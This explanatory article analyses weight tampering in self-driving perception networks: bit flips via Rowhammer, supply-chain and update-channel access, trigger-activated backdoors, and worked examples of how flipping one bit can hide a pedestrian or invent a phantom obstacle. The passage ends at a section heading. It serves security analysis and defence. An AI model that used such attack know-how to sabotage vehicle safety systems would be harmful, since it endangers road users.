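# Tampering with Neural-Network Weights in Self-Driving Perception: Missed Hazards and Phantom Obstacles

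## How a car's perception network works and who could alter it

A self-driving car must work out what is around it before deciding how to move. Engineers call this stage perception. Cameras supply images, many cars add radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), and neural networks turn the measurements into a description of the scene, such as a pedestrian on the kerb, a van ahead and a lane edge to the left. The networks' weights, the millions of learned numbers stored inside them, determine the output for every input.

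Weight tampering means deliberately changing the weights of a trained network, in a file, an update or working memory. Even with working cameras and an unaltered road, the car may then miss a real pedestrian or report an obstacle that does not exist. The amount of harm depends on the software between the network and the brakes, and on how hard the weights are to reach.

### From the camera to the brakes

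Autoware, an open-source software stack for self-driving vehicles, is a convenient example because its developers publish the design and many of the networks. The Autoware Foundation's *METEOR for Autoware* describes a research network from September 2026 with 54 million weights. The network takes one 768-by-432-pixel image from each of eight cameras and processes the set in about 70 milliseconds on an in-vehicle computer.

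An image enters the network as a grid of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes the results to the next layer. The first layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and deeper layers combine those into larger shapes. In METEOR, these feature-extracting layers feed twelve tasks, including finding vehicles and pedestrians, marking lanes and recognising traffic lights. An altered weight in these shared layers could therefore disturb all twelve tasks at once.

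Further layers, called heads, convert the features into detections. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) built a detector with three heads. One scores each point of the image as the possible centre of a pedestrian, one estimates the pedestrian's height, and one finely adjusts the position. The output is many candidate boxes, each with a confidence score, and several boxes often cover the same person.

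Ordinary program code, which has no weights, then filters the candidate boxes. It discards every candidate whose score falls below the confidence threshold. It also removes duplicates by keeping the highest-scoring box and deleting lower-scoring ones that overlap it by more than a set limit. For one of Autoware's camera detectors, TIER IV's *autoware tensorrt yolox* gives a confidence threshold of 0.35 and an overlap limit of 0.7, where overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Weight tampering changes the scores and boxes that go into these rules but doesn't change the rules themselves.

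The surviving boxes go to the tracker, the software that links detections across frames. The tracker in Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* predicts where each known object should be, matches new detections to those predictions, deletes old tracks and starts new ones, and publishes the result ten times a second. Trackers usually need more than one frame to add or remove an object. Under the rule described in *SlowPerception* (2024), a new object appears in the output only after the detector has found it in several consecutive frames, and an existing object disappears only after several frames without a match. A single-frame error therefore tends not to affect the driving.

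*ControlLoc* (2024) reports that an attack that fools only the detector must succeed in at least 98% of 60 consecutive frames to get past the tracker. That figure comes from research on input attacks, which manipulate what the sensors receive and leave the network unchanged. An altered weight stays altered from one frame to the next, but the resulting error may vary because the image changes as the car moves. A tracker also cannot repair detections that are consistently bad. *Adversarial Tracking* (2026) stresses that tracking depends heavily on the detector's accuracy, and shows that poor detections can break real tracks into fragments and create tracks for objects that don't exist.

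Finally, prediction software estimates where each tracked object will go, the planner chooses a path and speed, and a controller converts the plan into steering and braking. The planner can use data besides the object list. Autoware, for example, also sends it the lidar points that remain after a filter removes the ground, and by default that filter uses a geometric rule rather than a neural network. A pedestrian the detector misses can still appear in this data as a cluster of points. A car that relies on cameras alone has no lidar points to fall back on.

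Some newer systems plan a path without first producing a list of objects. Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* describes "learned driving", in which a single network maps sensor data directly to a path and represents pedestrians and lanes only implicitly. In *openpilot 0.11*, driver-assistance software from the company comma, the network's lane-line outputs are used only for display, and its lead-car outputs only for display and a fallback. The terms "missed" and "phantom" apply only loosely to such networks, because altered weights would produce a wrong path rather than a wrong entry in a list.

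### Missed objects, phantom objects and the threshold between them

A missed object, or false negative, is a real object that the system fails to report. A phantom object, or false positive, is a reported object that does not exist. Counting either requires a rule for matching detections to real objects. Feifel and colleagues match a detected box to a labelled pedestrian if their overlap exceeds 0.5. A pedestrian without a match is a miss, and a box without a match, or a second box on the same person, is a false positive. They then set aside false positives that are only the wrong size or slightly off a real pedestrian, and call the rest "ghost detections". Only ghost detections are phantoms in the sense that matters for braking, so a raw count of false positives can overstate how many imaginary obstacles a car would face.

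Raising the confidence threshold removes faint false candidates, but it also removes real pedestrians with low scores, such as those in fog or half behind a parked car. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) measured this trade-off for YOLOv8x, a widely used camera detector, without altering its weights. They set the threshold separately for each kind of weather so that the detector would miss no more than 20% of objects on average. At those settings, it produced between 1.6 and 6.2 false alarms per image in one collection of bad-weather images, and between 43 and 117 at night in a second collection. With a threshold tuned on clear days, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects after dark.

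Where to put the threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Taylor and colleagues write λ for the number of false alarms one would accept to avoid one miss. Suppose a candidate box has probability *p* of being a real object. Keeping it carries an expected cost of 1 − *p*, since it may be a false alarm, and dropping it carries an expected cost of λ*p*. Keeping is the cheaper choice when

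*p* ≥ 1/(1 + λ).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the system should keep any candidate object with at least a 10% chance of being real. This rule assumes that the scores contain information about which candidates are real. Tampering can destroy that information. Moving the threshold then still reduces one kind of error, but it adds far more of the other kind than it would have before the tampering.

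A phantom is also easier to notice than a miss, because it appears in the object list, where another sensor can contradict it. A miss, as Taylor and colleagues point out, "leaves no trace at run time". Neither error makes the computer report a malfunction. Engineers call a wrong output without an error signal silent corruption.

### Where the weights come from and where they sit

Developers set the weights through training. They show the network labelled images, measure how far its output is from the labels, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the gap. Feifel and colleagues repeated this for up to 50,000 steps with eight images at a time, starting from layers already trained to classify ordinary photographs. Because nobody chooses the individual values, nobody can tell whether a weight is right by looking at it. The reliable way to spot a changed weight is to compare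 it with a trusted copy.

After training, the weights exist in several forms. They leave the developer as a model file, which may reach the car inside a larger software update. According to Autoware Foundation's *BEVDet for Autoware*, which documents a six-camera detector, the vehicle's computer converts the downloaded file on first launch into a second one specific to its graphics processor and software version. When the car runs, the weights are loaded into working memory. *BARE-AI* (2026) lists the main memory chips (DRAM) and the smaller, faster memory on the processor as possible locations.

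The Autoware Foundation publishes a checksum, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, for every file in the METEOR repository. The checksum can reveal a change to the downloaded file, but not to the converted file that each computer builds for itself or to the copy in memory. A change to a file survives a restart and carries over to any copies made from it, while a change in memory lasts until the computer loads the weights again.

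The smallest possible change to memory is a bit flip, which turns one stored binary digit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Rowhammer is a way to cause bit flips by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows of memory. Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra bits to correct some bit flips and detect others.

### What the attacker wants and knows

To tamper with a network's weights, an attacker needs a way to change the stored numbers. Other requirements depend on the goal. The crudest goal, general failure, requires little else. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, assume an attacker who can read and write the weights but has no images and cannot run the network. That access was enough to wreck image classifiers and object detectors.

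Causing a single chosen error takes more precision, because everything else has to keep working. In *TFL* (2026), a study of language models, the attacker forces false answers to selected questions, typically with fewer than 50 bit flips, and tries to preserve the answers to unrelated ones. The attacker needs the full set of weights and some sample inputs to compute the effect of each change. The counterpart in a car would be a detector that misses cyclists but still finds everything else, though we cannot infer from a result on text how many flips that would take.

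The third goal is a backdoor, altered behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, describes the usual way of planting one, slipping images that contain the trigger into the training data. The guide puts direct manipulation of a model under a separate heading, "model poisoning", and Rowhammer under a third. Weight tampering as defined above covers any change someone makes to the weights of a finished network, regardless of method, so it spans more than one of these headings.

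Most studies make the "white-box" assumption that the attacker has complete knowledge of the network. *ObfusBFA* (2025) justifies this by noting that many developers use popular open-source models, whose weights anyone can download. This is true of Autoware. A commercial carmaker keeps its weights private, but if all cars of a type carry the same ones, an attacker could in principle extract them from a single unit bought for parts. The assumption is weaker if the weights change after delivery. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) considers an attacker who does not know the current weights because the operator may keep retraining the network on the data it processes.

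### Ways in

There are five broad routes to the weights, and they differ mostly in what the attacker must already have.

| Point of access | What it presupposes | What the attacker can change | Likely reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's supply chain | An insider's position, or control over a model, training program or build system that the developer relies on | The weights before release | Every car that receives the model |
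| Update channel | A way to make an altered package pass as genuine | The model file | Possibly a whole fleet |
| Compromised vehicle software | Code running on the perception computer with permission to write to the model file or its memory | File or memory | One car, or many if the way in works remotely |
| Physical access | Time with the vehicle, plus an open service interface or a defeated start-up check | Files and other software | Usually one car |
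| Memory faults | Code running on the same computer as the network, or fault-injection equipment at the chip, and memory without effective protection | Single bits in working memory | One car, until the weights reload |

The opportunity for physical tampering depends on who has the car and for how long. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, distinguish five attacker profiles: an owner with unlimited time, a workshop with hours or days, an unauthorised third party with minutes to hours, an analyst who buys a unit of the same type and takes it to a laboratory, and an attacker who works only through software and never touches the car. Owners do tamper with speed limiters and emission controls, with consequences for others, but they are easy to overlook as attackers because people rarely sabotage their own vehicles.

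Breier and Hou also reviewed ten published hardware attacks on automotive components. In seven, the attackers got in through a debugging, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update mechanism. Breier and Hou chose the ten cases by hand, so this proportion is not an estimate of how often real-world attacks use these routes. In all ten, the attackers were researchers working on units in their own possession. They targeted components such as keyless entry systems, immobilisers and gateway computers, and none altered a perception network. The attacks are indirectly relevant to weight tampering because someone who can run their own code on the perception computer, with sufficient privileges, can overwrite the model file.

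Rowhammer looks like a narrower threat to cars than the volume of research on it might suggest. The usual attacker in that research is, in the words of *ObfusBFA*, "an unprivileged user" on the same machine as the network. This fits a rented cloud server, but a car's perception computer has no such users unless the maker allows third-party software on it or an intruder has already got in. An intruder with permission to write to the weights doesn't need Rowhammer. Breier and Hou's general rule is that a harder attack adds no risk while an easier one can do the same damage. Memory faults therefore matter mainly when hostile code is running on an otherwise well-defended car but lacks permission to change the model. Breier and Hou add that researchers have mostly demonstrated these memory effects on platforms other than automotive microcontrollers, but this is weak reassurance because perception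 networks run on larger computers.

### Accidental faults and deliberate attacks

Bits in memory can also flip by accident, because of a stray particle or a failing cell. Reliability engineers studied the consequences for computers long before self-driving cars existed. In tampering, a person chooses the change, but the same altered weights and the same image produce the same output either way. *BARE-AI* therefore proposes a monitor that should catch any deviation from normal behaviour, whether it comes from an attack or a hardware fault.

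Studies of accidental bit flips are therefore useful evidence about attacks. If a random flip makes a detector miss a pedestrian, an attacker who could cause the same flip would get the same result. These studies can also show which layers and bits are sensitive.

Random trials cannot establish a worst case. Galil and colleagues flipped sign bits, the bits that make a number positive or negative, in 48 image classifiers. When they picked the bits at random, many of the networks showed no consistent loss of accuracy even after 100,000 flips. When they picked deliberately, two flips cut the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, by 99.8%. A network the size of METEOR, stored with eight bits per weight, has roughly 430 million bits, and a few thousand random trials would probably never touch the few that matter most. Engineers can also measure the rate of accidental faults and multiply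 it by the hours a fleet drives, but they cannot do this for attacks, which happen when someone decides to carry them out. An attacker may also add a trigger or take care to leave everything else working.

Attack studies can overstate what an attacker could do. Many of them flip bits in a software copy of the network, where every bit is equally easy to reach. In real memory only certain cells flip, and the weight an attacker wants to change may not be stored in one of them. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of networks that control robots, states that the positions an attacker can hit depend on the device, where the weights lie in memory, and the faults of that particular chip.

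## Why altering the weights differs from fooling the sensors

Let *x* be the sensor data, *w* the weights and *f*(*x*; *w*) the network's output. In an input attack, the attacker adds pixels or laser points *d* to the data, so the output becomes *f*(*x* + *d*; *w*). In weight tampering, *d* is instead a change to the stored weights, so the data stays the same and the output becomes *f*(*x*; *w* + *d*).

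A patch is a simple input attack. The one in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) overlays a pattern on each pedestrian in an image so that the detector fails to detect them. If *x* is the original image, *s* is the pattern, and *M* equals 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, the altered image is *x*(1 − *M*) + *sM*. The change to the image is therefore *d* = *M*(*s* − *x*), which is zero outside the patch. When an attacker instead flips the sign bit of a single weight *wᵢ*, the change *d* is −2*wᵢ* for that weight and zero for all the others, regardless of the camera image.

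The effect of an altered weight still depends on the scene. In a weighted sum *w*·*x* inside a layer, an input attack that adds *d* to *x* shifts the sum by *w*·*d*, while tampering that adds *d* to *w* shifts it by *d*·*x*. If the altered weight multiplies a zero, the sum doesn't change in that frame. An attacker who wants a steady error has to find weights that affect the output in most scenes.

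### Duration, reach, access and traces

An input attack works only while the false signal reaches the sensor. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly the effect fades, using recorded drives from the robotaxi company Waymo. It simulated an attacker who erases a vehicle from the lidar data, switching the attack on and off every 32 frames (about three seconds). One detector that combines four frames missed the vehicle about 90% of the time once all four were corrupted. One frame after the attack stopped, it missed the vehicle only about 15% of the time, although three of its four frames were still corrupted. An attacker who fools the sensors must therefore keep sending the false signal, often to a moving car, while one who alters the weights does not have to maintain the attack.

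A doctored road sign can fool every passing car with a susceptible detector, but only at that spot. Altered weights affect a car wherever it drives, and a tampered model file can reach every car the maker sends it to. Because the effect follows the car, crude tampering is easy to notice, since a detector that has lost most of its accuracy will probably fail on its first drive.

An input attack requires no access to the car's computer, but the attacker, or something the attacker left behind, must be near the car when the error happens. Weight tampering requires changing the stored numbers first, after which the attacker can be far away when the car fails. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) distinguishes physical access, which lets an attacker manipulate objects or exposed sensors, from the privileged access needed to modify model parameters.

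The formulas also suggest that crash investigators could tell the two attacks apart by running the car's raw sensor recordings, if they have them, through a trusted copy of the network. The copy should repeat the mistake after an input attack, because the false pattern is in the recording, but give the correct answer after weight tampering. A correct answer would point to the car's computer but would not prove an attack, because an accidental memory fault would look the same, and a restart would have removed any change that was only in working memory. Galil and colleagues similarly note that a victim may suspect an attack, but without an identifiable source it is hard to attribute the damage or respond to it.

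### Patches, projected images and false lidar returns

| Attack | How long it lasts | What it affects | Presence near the car | Access to the car's computer | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | While the patch is in view | Any susceptible car that sees it | Someone must place it | None | The patch itself, and camera recordings |
| Projected or displayed image | While the projector or screen is on | Cars within view | Equipment must be nearby | None, though the attacker may need to hack a screen | Camera recordings |
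| False or erased lidar returns | While the laser stays aimed at the sensor | Usually one car at a time | Equipment must be nearby | None | Lidar recordings |
| Weight tampering | Until someone restores or reloads the weights | Every scene the car meets, possibly a whole fleet | None at the time of the error | Write access or a way to cause bit flips | An altered file, or nothing after a restart |

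Patches have become easier to prepare. Cao and colleagues train theirs on one publicly available detector and a set of low-resolution photographs, then apply it to other detectors and driving images. They use an unusually strict measure, counting an image as a success only if at least one pedestrian has no detected box touching them, because a car would still brake if it detected part of a pedestrian. In tests on 11 detectors and nine datasets, the patch succeeded in at most 52% of images on new detectors and at most 54% on new datasets. The patch was added digitally, so these results don't measure how often a printed one would work on a road.

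Projected images need even less preparation. Gupta and Passerone describe attacks in which electronic displays show fake pedestrians, vehicles or speed limits, causing cars to brake hard or speed. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) projected false lane lines onto a track for small research cars. The cars steered well away from their normal path, and the attack added almost no load to their computers because the network was processing an ordinary image of a misleading scene.

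*ATLAS* covers both phantom and missed objects in lidar. Zhang, Panse and colleagues tested nine detectors on 195 drives of about 20 seconds each. To create a phantom vehicle, they inserted between 100 and 1,000 laser points copied from real vehicles, usually 15 to 20 metres ahead. The success rate ranged from 7% to 54%, depending on the detector, the number of points and whether the phantom stood still or kept pace with the car. To hide a real vehicle, they deleted nearly all the points in a sector around it. When the sector was 20 degrees wide, the detectors missed the vehicle in 94% to 100% of cases.

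The simulation uses removal rates that other researchers measured on real equipment, but nobody has yet repeated the whole comparison with real lasers. The figures for hidden vehicles may also be too high, because Zhang, Panse and colleagues count a vehicle as missed unless a detected box overlaps it by at least 0.7. A car that the detector reports slightly out of place therefore counts as hidden. Cao and colleagues designed their stricter measure to avoid this problem.

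An error in the detector's output does not necessarily cause an accident. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences, found that many attacks lack the precision or persistence to affect driving. A phantom usually has to appear close to the car to cause hard braking, and close objects are the hardest to fake because they produce dense lidar returns and fill more of the camera image. They judged that faking an object within five metres of a modern lidar was still difficult. An attacker who alters the weights avoids the difficulties of aiming and timing a sensor attack, but still has to produce an error in the right place for long enough to affect driving.

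### Why defences for the input leave the weights exposed

Adversarial training is the standard way to harden a network against input attacks. Developers add manipulated images to the training data and teach the network to give the right answer anyway. Formally, they look for weights *w* that minimise the average of

max over *d* in *D* of *L*(*f*(*x* + *d*; *w*), *y*),

where *y* is the correct answer, *L* measures the error and *D* is the set of input changes they want the network to withstand. The maximum covers changes to *x* only. Whatever robustness the training achieves is stored in *w*, the very numbers that weight tampering changes. Nothing in this procedure prepares the network for *w* + *d*.

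Image filtering doesn't protect against tampered weights. A filter *g* smooths or clips the image before the network processes it, to destroy any pattern the attacker has added. When the attacker changes the weights instead, the image has no such pattern, and the output *f*(*g*(*x*); *w* + *d*) still depends on the altered weights *w* + *d*.

Checks on the network's output are more useful because they can catch an error without knowing its cause. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe defences that look for objects with implausible motion or detections that flicker between frames. Such a check could flag a pedestrian who vanishes halfway across an empty road, whether a patch or a bit flip caused the error. But many of these checks rely on input attacks being imprecise and intermittent, and carefully altered weights could cause a precise and persistent error. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment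 of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) recommends adversarial training, sensor fusion or runtime detection against attacks on sensor data, model outputs and network behaviour. Of these, only sensor fusion and runtime detection are likely to help against altered weights.

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors, and how much it helps depends on where this happens. *SoK*, another review (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), distinguishes late fusion, in which each sensor's own network produces detections that the system then matches, from early fusion, in which the system combines the sensor data before detecting anything. Suppose someone has altered only the camera network in a late-fusion car. If the car accepts an object that either sensor reports, lidar can still detect a pedestrian the camera network misses, but the car also accepts the camera network's phantom obstacles. If both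 sensors must agree, the car rejects the phantoms but also misses the pedestrian. In an early-fusion car, a single network processes the data from both sensors, so altering its weights can corrupt the detections even when both sensors work perfectly.

*ATLAS* shows that a network combining data from several sensors doesn't necessarily detect an object that only the intact sensor picks up. One of the nine detectors, LoGoNet, uses both camera and lidar data. When the simulated attack erased a vehicle from the lidar data in a 20-degree sector, LoGoNet missed the vehicle every time (by the 0.7-overlap measure), although the camera image still showed it. This attack altered the input, not the weights, but it suggests that an intact camera wouldn't necessarily protect such a network if someone tampered with its lidar-processing layers.

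Attackers can also fool two sensors together. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) reports that coordinated false camera and lidar signals produced a phantom in 342 of 400 attempts. That attack required two matching signals, whereas one permission might be enough to alter the weights of both networks if their files are on the same computer. A second sensor therefore adds the most protection when its network is stored separately, or when it feeds a check that has no weights, such as the geometric filter Autoware applies to lidar points.

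### The argument that weight changes are the greater threat

Using self-driving cars as an example, Galil and colleagues argue that attacks like theirs are "a far more potent threat" than the alternatives. They write that manipulating pixels in real time requires continuous communication with the vehicle and heavy computation. Putting stickers on road signs requires access to the surroundings, and the car can check what it sees against other traffic information. Earlier attacks on weights needed data and a long search for the right bits, while theirs requires only access to the weights and flipping the signs of a few of them.

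The comparison is fair for attacks on pixels inside the car. When Nguyen and colleagues ran one on their small cars, recalculating the altered image in repeated steps, the attack slowed processing and lowered the frame rate. The comparison is much less fair for attacks from outside. Cao and colleagues prepare their patch beforehand and never communicate with the car, and the lidar attacks in *ATLAS* rely only on publicly known scan patterns. Galil and colleagues make a stronger point about cross-checking, because a second sensor may contradict the false reading a sticker causes. But Zhang, Luo and colleagues found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against a system with sensor fusion, so we know little about how often the cross-check works.

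The larger problem is that Galil and colleagues compare effort and damage only once the attacker can already write to the weights. The risk from an attack is roughly the probability that someone gains the necessary access multiplied by the damage they can then do. A patch attack requires access to a public road, while weight tampering requires a way to change the stored weights, which is much harder to get and which Galil and colleagues didn't demonstrate on a car. They also acknowledge that their attack may be less effective if only part of the model is writable.

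Their evidence on damage is also limited because they tested detectors on everyday photographs, without a tracker, a planner or a second sensor. Near-total failure of a detector is severe, but it is also the easiest kind for a car to detect, for example because the object list is empty on a busy street.

The argument holds if an attacker can already write to the weights. Tampering is then easier to sustain than an input attack, works in more places and doesn't require anyone at the roadside. Whether it is the greater threat overall depends on how often attackers could gain that access, which none of these studies estimates.

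### The objection that an attacker could simply command the brakes

Someone who can write to the car's memory may have no reason to alter the weights, since they could instead tell the car to brake or steer. This is the main objection to treating weight tampering as a separate danger, and it has support in Breier and Hou's rule that a harder attack adds no risk where an easier one does the same damage.

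Nguyen and colleagues' experiments show how easy the direct route can be. Their cars use a single camera and a network that predicts a point on the road to steer towards. Assuming the attacker had already broken in, the researchers replaced the network's output before it reached the steering controller. This caused a large, consistent steering error and took very little computation. The objection is correct for a small car where one software pipeline runs from the camera to the motors.

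A production car may separate these functions. Khan and colleagues describe dedicated control units that carry out steering, acceleration and braking commands. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists tampered models and injected control commands as attacks on different layers of the vehicle, with different protections. If the brake controller accepts commands only from an authenticated planner, an intruder on the perception computer can't operate the brakes directly, but can still influence braking by corrupting the information the planner receives about the road.

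A stronger objection is that an intruder who controls the perception computer could leave the weights alone and forge the object list, adding or deleting objects at will, which would be simpler and far more precise. Weight tampering therefore makes sense mainly for an attacker who can change the stored numbers but not the running program. A supplier of trained models is in that position, and perhaps an attacker limited to Rowhammer is too. *DeepNcode* (2024), a proposal for protecting weights, argues that Rowhammer can alter weights in working memory but not program code in flash memory. This is plausible for small embedded chips, but the distinction is weaker for larger computers, which usually copy their programs into working memory as well.

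An attacker might also choose to alter the weights because the tampering can be easier to conceal. If the brakes engage without a request from the planner, the mismatch may appear in the vehicle's logs. If an altered detector misses a pedestrian at night, every later component still responds correctly to the input it received, and unaltered detectors also miss pedestrians at night. The changes must be selective to stay hidden this way, because a detector that suddenly recognises nothing doesn't resemble one making ordinary errors. Even then, investigators with raw recordings and a trusted copy of the network could find the discrepancy.

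The strongest reply is that someone who tampers with a model file before release doesn't have to break into any car, because the maker distributes the change to the whole fleet. An attacker at that point might also be able to insert malicious braking code, but code is easier to inspect. A reviewer can read a routine that applies the brakes on a certain date, whereas a wrong weight looks like any other. Makers may also get models from outside suppliers who never touch the control software. The objection therefore applies mainly to an intruder who already controls a whole car, and much less to someone who can reach only the model.

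### Altered weights that wait for a visual trigger

An attacker can also combine the two methods by altering the weights to create a backdoor with a visual trigger. If *t* is the trigger pattern, the attacker wants *f*(*x*; *w* + *d*) to be almost the same as *f*(*x*; *w*) in ordinary scenes, but *f*(*x* + *t*; *w* + *d*) to contain the chosen error. The original network would handle *x* + *t* correctly, so the error requires both the trigger and the altered weights.

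An attacker can plant such a backdoor without access to training. *Deep TROJ* (2024) describes doing this while the network is in use, by making the computer read a substitute block of weights from memory. The attacker must know the model's weights and where the computer stores them, or be able to work out this information.

A trigger removes some of the drawbacks of each method. A patch for an unaltered network has to exploit a weakness the network already has, so even an optimised patch often fails on an unfamiliar detector. With a backdoor, the attacker creates the weakness and can choose a plain sticker or a common object to activate it. Unlike crude weight damage, a backdoor can go unnoticed in test drives, because the car drives normally until the trigger appears. If a whole fleet carries the altered file, the trigger also determines which cars fail and where.

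In exchange, the attacker again depends on what the camera sees. Someone has to place the trigger, unless it is an object that cars already encounter, and dirt, distance or an image filter may stop it from working. The trigger can also mislead investigators, who might find an odd sticker at the scene and suspect an ordinary patch attack. A trusted copy of the network, run on the same recording, would still detect the pedestrian despite the sticker, which would suggest that the weights had been altered.

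## How one changed number can erase an object or invent one

How much a bit flip changes a weight depends on the bit's position and on how the computer stores the number. Flipping one bit can change the weight by less than a millionth of its value, while flipping another can multiply it by more than 10³⁸.

### How computers store weights

Software for training networks typically stores each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, a binary version of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign *s*, eight bits hold an exponent *e*, and 23 bits hold a fraction *m* between 0 and 1. The value is

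(−1)^*s* × 2^(*e* − 127) × (1 + *m*).

The weight 0.05 equals 1.6 × 2⁻⁵, so *e* is 122, or 01111010 in binary. The leftmost bit is worth 128, so flipping it from 0 to 1 raises *e* to 250 and turns 0.05 into about 1.7 × 10³⁷.

Many networks use shorter formats to save memory and time. The standard 16-bit format has only five exponent bits, so flipping the top one from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent. This multiplies a weight of 0.05 by 2¹⁶, giving about 3,277. Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, has eight exponent bits, like the 32-bit format, so a flip can cause the same enormous jump.

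In the common 8-bit format, each weight is a whole number from −128 to 127 multiplied by a scale that many weights share. With a scale of 0.01, the computer stores 0.03 as 3. The top bit is worth −128, so flipping it changes the stored 3 to −125 and the weight from 0.03 to −1.25.

| Format | Weight before | Flipped bit | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 0.05 | Sign | −0.05 |
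| 32-bit floating point | 0.05 | Top exponent bit (0 to 1) | About 1.7 × 10³⁷ |
| 32-bit floating point | 0.05 | Next exponent bit (1 to 0) | About 2.7 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 32-bit floating point | 0.05 | Top fraction bit (1 to 0) | About 0.034 |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.05 | Top exponent bit (0 to 1) | About 3,277 |
| 8-bit integer, scale 0.01 | 0.03 | Top bit (0 to 1) | −1.25 |
| 8-bit integer, scale 0.01 | 0.03 | Lowest bit (1 to 0) | 0.02 |

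*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for protecting the memory of AI chips, derives general limits on how much a flipped bit can change a floating-point number. A sign flip changes a weight by exactly twice its size, and a single fraction flip changes it by at most half its size. Flipping an exponent bit from 1 to 0 shrinks the weight, so the change can't exceed the weight's size. Only flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 can produce a practically unlimited error. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) extends the analysis to a whole weighted sum with random flips in every weight and finds that exponent errors dominate there too.

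Most trained weights are close to zero, and every weight between −2 and 2 has 0 as its top exponent bit. Flipping that bit to 1 therefore nearly always increases the weight's magnitude enormously. If the original magnitude is at least 1 but less than 2, the flip makes every exponent bit 1, a pattern reserved for infinity and for "not a number" (NaN), the result of an undefined calculation. A NaN can ruin the whole output, but software can easily check for one.

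Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight can turn one of the smallest weights in a layer into one of the largest and reverse its sign, although the weight can't leave its fixed range. This explains why attackers favour the top bit. *DeepNcode* counted 158,310 weight changes made by three published attacks on 8-bit networks, and 80.4% of them altered the top bit.

### A worked example of one detector score

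Consider the last step of a simplified detector, which scores one candidate box for the presence of a pedestrian. Earlier layers have summarised the box in a single number *h*, the feature. The confidence score is

score = sigmoid(*w*·*h* + *b*), where sigmoid(*z*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)).

The sigmoid converts any number into a score between 0 and 1. The bias *b* is a learned number that the network adds regardless of the image, and an attacker might change it like any other weight. Let *w* = 1.5, *b* = −1 and the confidence threshold be 0.5. A pedestrian gives *h* = 2, so the sum is 1.5 × 2 − 1 = 2 and the score is 0.88. Empty road gives *h* = −2, so the sum is −4 and the score is 0.018. Only the pedestrian's score is above the threshold, so the detector reports only the pedestrian.

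Reversing the sign of *w* changes the pedestrian's sum to −1.5 × 2 − 1 = −4 and the empty road's to −1.5 × (−2) − 1 = 2. The two sums swap, so one changed number hides the pedestrian and creates a phantom obstacle on the empty road.

Changing the bias shifts both sums in the same direction, so it can cause only one kind of error at a time. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a sum of zero, so the network misses the pedestrian if *b* falls below −3 and detects a phantom obstacle on the road if *b* rises above 3. Between those values, both decisions stay correct.

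| Change | Pedestrian's score | Empty road's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.018 | Correct |
| *w* from 1.5 to −1.5 | 0.018 | 0.88 | Miss and phantom |
| *w* from 1.5 to almost 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 | Miss only |
| *b* from −1 to −4 | 0.27 | 0.0009 | Miss only |
| *b* from −1 to 4 | 0.999 | 0.73 | Phantom only |
| *b* from −1 to 1 | 0.98 | 0.12 | Still correct |

The bias effect also occurs in full-sized networks. Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2024), in *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, studied a network that labels every pixel of a driving scene as road, lane marking, sky and so on, choosing the label with the highest score. They flipped the top exponent bit of one label's bias in the last layer. If the bias was negative, the network never assigned that label again, and if it was positive, the network assigned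 that label to every pixel. They predicted from how often each label normally appears that such a flip would mislabel 37% of pixels on average, and they measured 34%.

The simplified worked example assumes a single feature, with equal and opposite values for pedestrian and road, and leaves out the tracker and other sensors. A real detector adds up far more terms. In RetinaNet, which Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, each score is a sum of 2,304 products (256 features at each of nine neighbouring positions).

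The negative feature value is the least realistic assumption. Many networks, including RetinaNet just before its final layer, apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Empty road would then give *h* = 0 and a score of 0.27. Reversing the sign of *w* would still hide the pedestrian, but the road's score would stay at 0.27, so no phantom would appear.

With ReLU, flipping the sign of a negative weight can create a phantom. Suppose a lamp post also gives *h* = 2, but the detector has a second feature that responds to poles, with a weight of −1.5. If the post gives that feature a value of 2, the sum is 3 − 3 − 1 = −1, and the detector ignores the post. Changing the pole weight to +1.5 raises the sum to 5, and the detector reports a pedestrian with a score of 0.99. Real pedestrians who don't trigger the pole feature still score 0.88, so the detector seems to work normally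 until a lamp post comes into view.

Eight-bit weights have no separate sign bit, but flipping one bit can still turn a positive weight negative. With a scale of 0.02, the computer stores a weight of 1.5 as 75. Flipping the top bit changes 75 to −53, which makes the weight −1.06. In the original example, the score for the pedestrian (*h* = 2) then falls to 0.04, and the score for the empty road (*h* = −2) rises to 0.75.

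### How an error in an early layer spreads

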